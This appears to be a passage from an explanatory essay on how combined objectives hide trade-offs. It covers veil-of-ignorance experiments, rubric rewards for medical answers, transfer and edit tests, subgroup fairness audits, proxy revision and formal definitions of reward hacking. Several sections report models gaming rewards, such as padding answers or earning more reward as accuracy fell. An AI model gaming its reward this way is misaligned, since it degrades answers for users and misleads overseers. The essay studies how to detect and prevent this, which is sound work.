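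Frohlich and Oppenheimer think these results give the floor some ethical standing. The agreement is impressive, but students dividing modest sums were not risking their liberty or their whole future, the stakes that made Rawls cautious. The choice of a floor also did not refute his argument from intolerable outcomes, since a floor removes such outcomes. The philosopher R. M. Hare had similarly observed that people insure their houses against fire because losing one would be a calamity, but do not spend everything they have on improving their worst outcome.

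### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to AI. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields ranged from poor to rich, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged. Some participants already knew their field, and others chose before learning it.

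In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were about nine times as high behind the veil, though the estimate was imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In two larger studies, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the other three players were bots. It was not statistically significant in the last study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results.

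Participants then received a new field and chose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but now stood to lose by it, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, as 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept to their choice.

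Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choices mainly to fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness.

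The study calls its principle of helping the disadvantaged "prioritarian", but describes it as maximizing the minimum outcome, which is maximin. Participants weren't offered a principle with a floor, so the study can't show whether people prefer maximin to the compromise that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. The two results are compatible, since people who want a decent minimum may well choose to help the worst-off when the only alternative is the largest total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a mixed principle for AI.

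### When the components are criteria

The components of a rubric for medical advice are criteria instead of people, so much of the moral argument doesn't apply. Nobody could turn out to be a criterion, so it makes no sense to assume an equal chance of being each one. A neglected criterion can't resent its treatment or withdraw from an agreement, so the strains of commitment give no reason to raise the lowest score. The requirement that exchanging positions makes no difference also fails, because it expresses the equal standing of persons, and there is no reason to give equal weight to a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water.

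Harsanyi's theorem carries over formally to criteria, because its proof works for any set of utility functions. Its third premise requires the designer to be indifferent between two ways of answering whenever they have the same expected score on each criterion. For example, one medical model might give both the right decision and a suitable caution half the time, and neither otherwise. Another might always give exactly one of the two, each half the time. Both models have a 50 percent success rate on each criterion, so every weighted sum ranks them equally. If the caution is useless without the right decision, the first model is clearly better, and the premise is false. This is a reason to group or gate such criteria that doesn't depend on fairness.

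The equal-chance argument has a closer counterpart when users want different things. If each user cares about only one criterion, a designer who doesn't know which one can weight each criterion by the share of users who care about it. The weighted sum is then the expected benefit to a randomly chosen user. But each component now represents a group of users, so those with rare needs can make the same complaint as clinic A's patients.

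Harsanyi's objection to maximin is at least as strong for criteria as for people, since a trivial criterion that a model can barely improve could take up all its training. The lowest score deserves priority only if a failure there spoils the rest, or if it may reveal an error in the reward. Scores on different criteria also need comparable units, just as different people's utilities do, as the unequal reward gains in rubric rewards showed. Criteria lack even the facts about how someone's life is going that could show which scale is right.

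## Testing an objective for hidden redistribution

A designer can choose a rule for good reasons and still miss some of the trades it lets an optimizer make. Five checks can find many of these trades. The designer runs a transfer test and an edit test before any optimization, then watches the components separately, audits subgroups and revises the objective as the optimizer works.

### Moving a little from one component to another

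The transfer test measures how the aggregate changes when a small amount of resource moves from one component to another. Suppose the health authority moves 4 units from clinic A to clinic D. A's score falls from 30 to 29 and D's rises from 60 to 64. The reverse transfer raises A's score to 31 and lowers D's to 56.

| Rule | 4 units from A to D | 4 units from D to A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +3 | −3 |
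| Clinics scoring at least 50 | No change | No change |
| Second-lowest score | No change | No change |
| Product of the scores | +3.1% | −3.6% |
| Power mean, p = −1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Average of the two lowest scores | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Minimum | −1 | +1 |

The sum and the product increase when units are taken from the worst-off clinic. The count and the second-lowest score don't change, which is not much safer, because any slight reason to make the transfer would then be enough. The mean at p = −1 falls whichever way units move between A and D, because D scores twice as much as A, and at that ratio no transfer between them raises this mean.

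The authority should move units of resource because the optimizer does. If the authority instead lowered A by one point and raised D by one, the sum would stay the same, and the test would miss the incentive to take from A.

The test should also try every pair in both directions. Moving 4 units from A to D leaves the count at two, but moving them from A to B brings B to 50 and raises the count to three. There are 12 possible transfers among four clinics and 870 among the criteria of a 30-criterion rubric, which a computer can easily check if it has a formula for the aggregate.

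Repeating a transfer that raises the aggregate shows how far the optimizer would take it. Under the sum, every 4 units moved from A to D add 3 points until D reaches 100 and A has fallen to 20. Under the product, the gains shrink and stop when A is at 22.5 and D is at 90.

### Editing answers before training

A researcher can test a rubric reward, which has no budget to reallocate, by editing an answer and seeing how its score changes, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, covering more edits and more ways of combining the criteria than the first section did.

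| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control. It keeps the meaning, so a change of about one point reflects only the judge's sensitivity to wording.

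Combining edits gives a better idea of what an optimizer could sacrifice without losing reward. Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop the key advice, name an extra item and still score higher. If the effects of the two edits are additive, the same answer loses 1.1 points under grouping and keeps its score under ProRubric. Deleting the key advice lowers the score by at most 2.2 points under any of the four rewards, so even the rebuilt reward protects it weakly.

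The test requires little scoring. The researchers used six edits, including one that only partly satisfied a criterion, so each reward needed about 2,100 scored answers, compared with 153,600 for a training run in the same paper.

The results agree fairly well with what happened when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on these rewards, since the weighted sum did the most damage to medical answers. They predicted the effects of training less well in other fields. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The weighted sum therefore rewarded padding almost as much in writing as in medicine, yet training improved the writing. An edit test shows which changes raise the reward, but a model may learn a better way to earn the same reward.

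### Watching the components during optimization

Once optimization begins, the designer needs a measure that the optimizer is not trying to raise. For a rubric reward, this can be a set of criteria kept out of training, like the physicians' criteria in the medical experiment. A judge other than the training judge should score them. In that experiment, a judge from the training judge's family passed some answers that the main judge failed. This happened on 27.5 percent of the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45 percent after training with the weighted sum. Growing disagreement between two judges is therefore a warning sign in itself.

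The designer should also report each component alongside the total. For the clinics, a monthly report could give the total and the largest fall at any clinic since the start. Verma, whose search agent earned more reward as its accuracy fell, recommends logging every part of a combined reward and checking how much each one actually contributes. A part with a small weight can still dominate if its scores vary widely. A part with a weight of 0.1 and scores from 0 to 50 can move the total by 5 points, while one with a weight of 1 and scores from 0 to 2 can move it by only 2.

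Verma's rule is to stop and audit the reward if it climbs while held-out accuracy falls. The test must be large enough to distinguish a fall from noise. An accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One version of Verma's agent scored 66.7 percent on trivia questions in the smaller test but only 55.6 percent in the larger one.

Most of the damage in the medical experiment came early, so a developer who first checked halfway through training would have been too late to prevent it.

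### Auditing subgroups

A component is often an average over many people, and some of them can lose while the average stays the same. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which every reported group looks fair. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants and approves loans as follows.

| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
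| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can reject every black woman and every white man while audits by race and by sex find no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can happen without any intention to discriminate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes work from 2019 in which common methods for making algorithms fair often equalized results across the reported groups but left substantial disparities between combinations of those groups.

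To test for this, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate:

share of the population × |overall rate − subgroup's rate| ≤ γ.

The designer chooses the limit γ, and the inequality must hold for every subgroup. Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their value is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while the value for women as a whole is zero.

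Multiplying each group's disparity by its size keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it also gives them less protection. With γ at 0.01, a group with 25 percent of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 4 percentage points, while a group with 2 percent can differ by up to 50. The audit therefore involves a tradeoff between group size and disadvantage, which the designer should examine too.

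### The cost of searching every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues count 2^d subgroups for d protected attributes, or 262,144 for 18 attributes. Checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical as d grows, so the researchers turn the audit into a prediction problem.

If a lender treats a subgroup differently, membership in it helps predict the lender's decisions. In the example, guessing that the lender rejects black women and approves everyone else correctly predicts 300 of the 400 decisions, while guessing approval every time correctly predicts 200. Conversely, a rule that uses race and sex to predict decisions better than the overall approval rate must identify a subgroup with a disparity. An auditor can therefore train a simple model to predict the decisions and examine the subgroup it identifies.

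Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the standard learning-theory problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance, even if no available rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves every case, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) contrasts stagnation in auditing such large families of subgroups with progress on families small enough to list.

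The worst case may be rare in practice. Kearns and colleagues built a training method in which a Learner fits a model and an Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. The Learner then refits the model with a penalty for that violation, and the process repeats. They tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and defining subgroups by 18 mostly racial attributes. It found models that were much more accurate than always predicting low crime and much fairer to subgroups than models trained without regard to fairness. But they tested the models on the same communities they had used for training, so the result shows that the search can work, but not that the fairness carries over to new data.

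### When a subgroup is too small

Suppose a lender rejects half of all applicants and an auditor finds four people with a particular combination of attributes, all of them rejected. This would happen by chance one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. Five rejections out of five would meet it. If the lender rejected 80 percent of all applicants, the group would need at least 14 people, all rejected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates such limits for different group sizes and overall rejection rates.

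Searching many groups makes chance findings more likely. At the 5 percent significance level, an auditor who tested 262,144 groups with no real disparities could expect about 13,000 false alarms. Kearns and colleagues also point out that if the auditor may define a group after seeing the model's errors, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups that a limited family of rules can describe.

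A training method can also try to correct these false alarms. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a penalty that largely ignores a disparity until there is enough evidence that it is real. Its tests involved at most a few hundred subgroups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a different measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, because it needs relatively few samples.

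*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) chooses which cases to examine, looks for the largest gap between any two groups and tracks which group is ahead. A test for redistribution needs that direction, because an absolute gap of 10 points does not show who gained. An audit also describes only the model it examined. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) considers what auditors can establish when the owner may later change the model, a problem that arises at every step of training.

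### Revising the objective as optimization proceeds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually do great harm. They also studied a version of their model in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy.

Being able to intervene does not guarantee any benefit. Before the first review, a robot could destroy a large amount of something the proxy leaves out to gain a tiny amount of something the proxy includes. If the person has to prepare for the worst possible robot, the best choice is to switch it off immediately.

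Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute outside the proxy only to improve one in it. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, those with the most utility per unit of cost, small gains in it also increase the person's utility. The person can keep gaining by choosing a new proxy this way at each review, if the robot moves slowly enough between reviews.

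If the authority forgot clinic D but set a speed limit of 5 units a month on the optimizer, D could lose at most 5 points before the next review, though someone would still have to check D to notice the loss.

These revisions improve on the starting point but may not reach the best outcome. To reach it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to hold every ignored attribute constant. At each review, the person counts only the most and least sensitive attributes. The table applies this to the earlier content recommender, with the same limit on users' attention.

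| Attributes counted | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Revising the proxy four times reaches the highest possible utility, even though each version counts at most two attributes. A fixed proxy of revenue and engagement quality ends at a utility of 14.1.

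The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Utility and cost must be smooth, returns must not increase, and costs per unit must not fall. The robot must be able to leave the ignored attributes unchanged, and it must not prevent the person from changing the proxy or switching it off. Neth's objection about measuring sensitivities also applies at every review. In practice, the most useful parts of the result are probably the speed limit and the advice to keep asking which neglected component now matters most.

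### When two objectives can never conflict

It would be better to have a proxy that needed no watching. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the two reward functions. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can lower the true reward.

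Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers.

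This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. When two weighted sums have different exchange rates, some trade raises one and lowers the other. For example, if the proxy is A's score plus D's and the true value counts A twice, lowering A by 1 and raising D by 1.5 adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true value.

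It does not help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to require the agent to act almost without randomness. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent has a finite list of at least two policies that behave differently. But a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, so the stricter result is more relevant.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies the wrong way, even if the difference is tiny or no optimizer would find those policies. They cite an earlier study in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies caused reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a flawed proxy does not always lead to harm.

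*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes another definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training, and reward hacking occurs if maximizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than that policy did. This is easier to test, but it can miss redistribution when the true reward is a total. When the authority forgot clinic D, D fell to 0 but the total over all four clinics rose from 198 to 209, so the result would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

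### Transfers nobody thought to try

An objective that passes every transfer test may still reward a transfer that wasn't tested. If the authority had moved only 2 units at a time between pairs of clinics, no transfer would have changed the number of clinics scoring at least 50. Moving 2 units from A and 2 from C to B at once would have raised B to 50 and brought the count to three. Testing every combination of components and amounts is impossible for a long rubric.

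Edit tests depend even more on imagination. The researchers who edited the medical answers based their edits on what trained models do, but a designer with a new objective has no trained models to copy. The edits also covered only harms that someone could describe in advance.

Running the optimizer briefly where it can do no damage partly addresses this problem, because it may find transfers that the designer missed. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment. After the trial run, the designer can look for components that fell, turn each unexpected loss into a new transfer or edit, and run the tests again.
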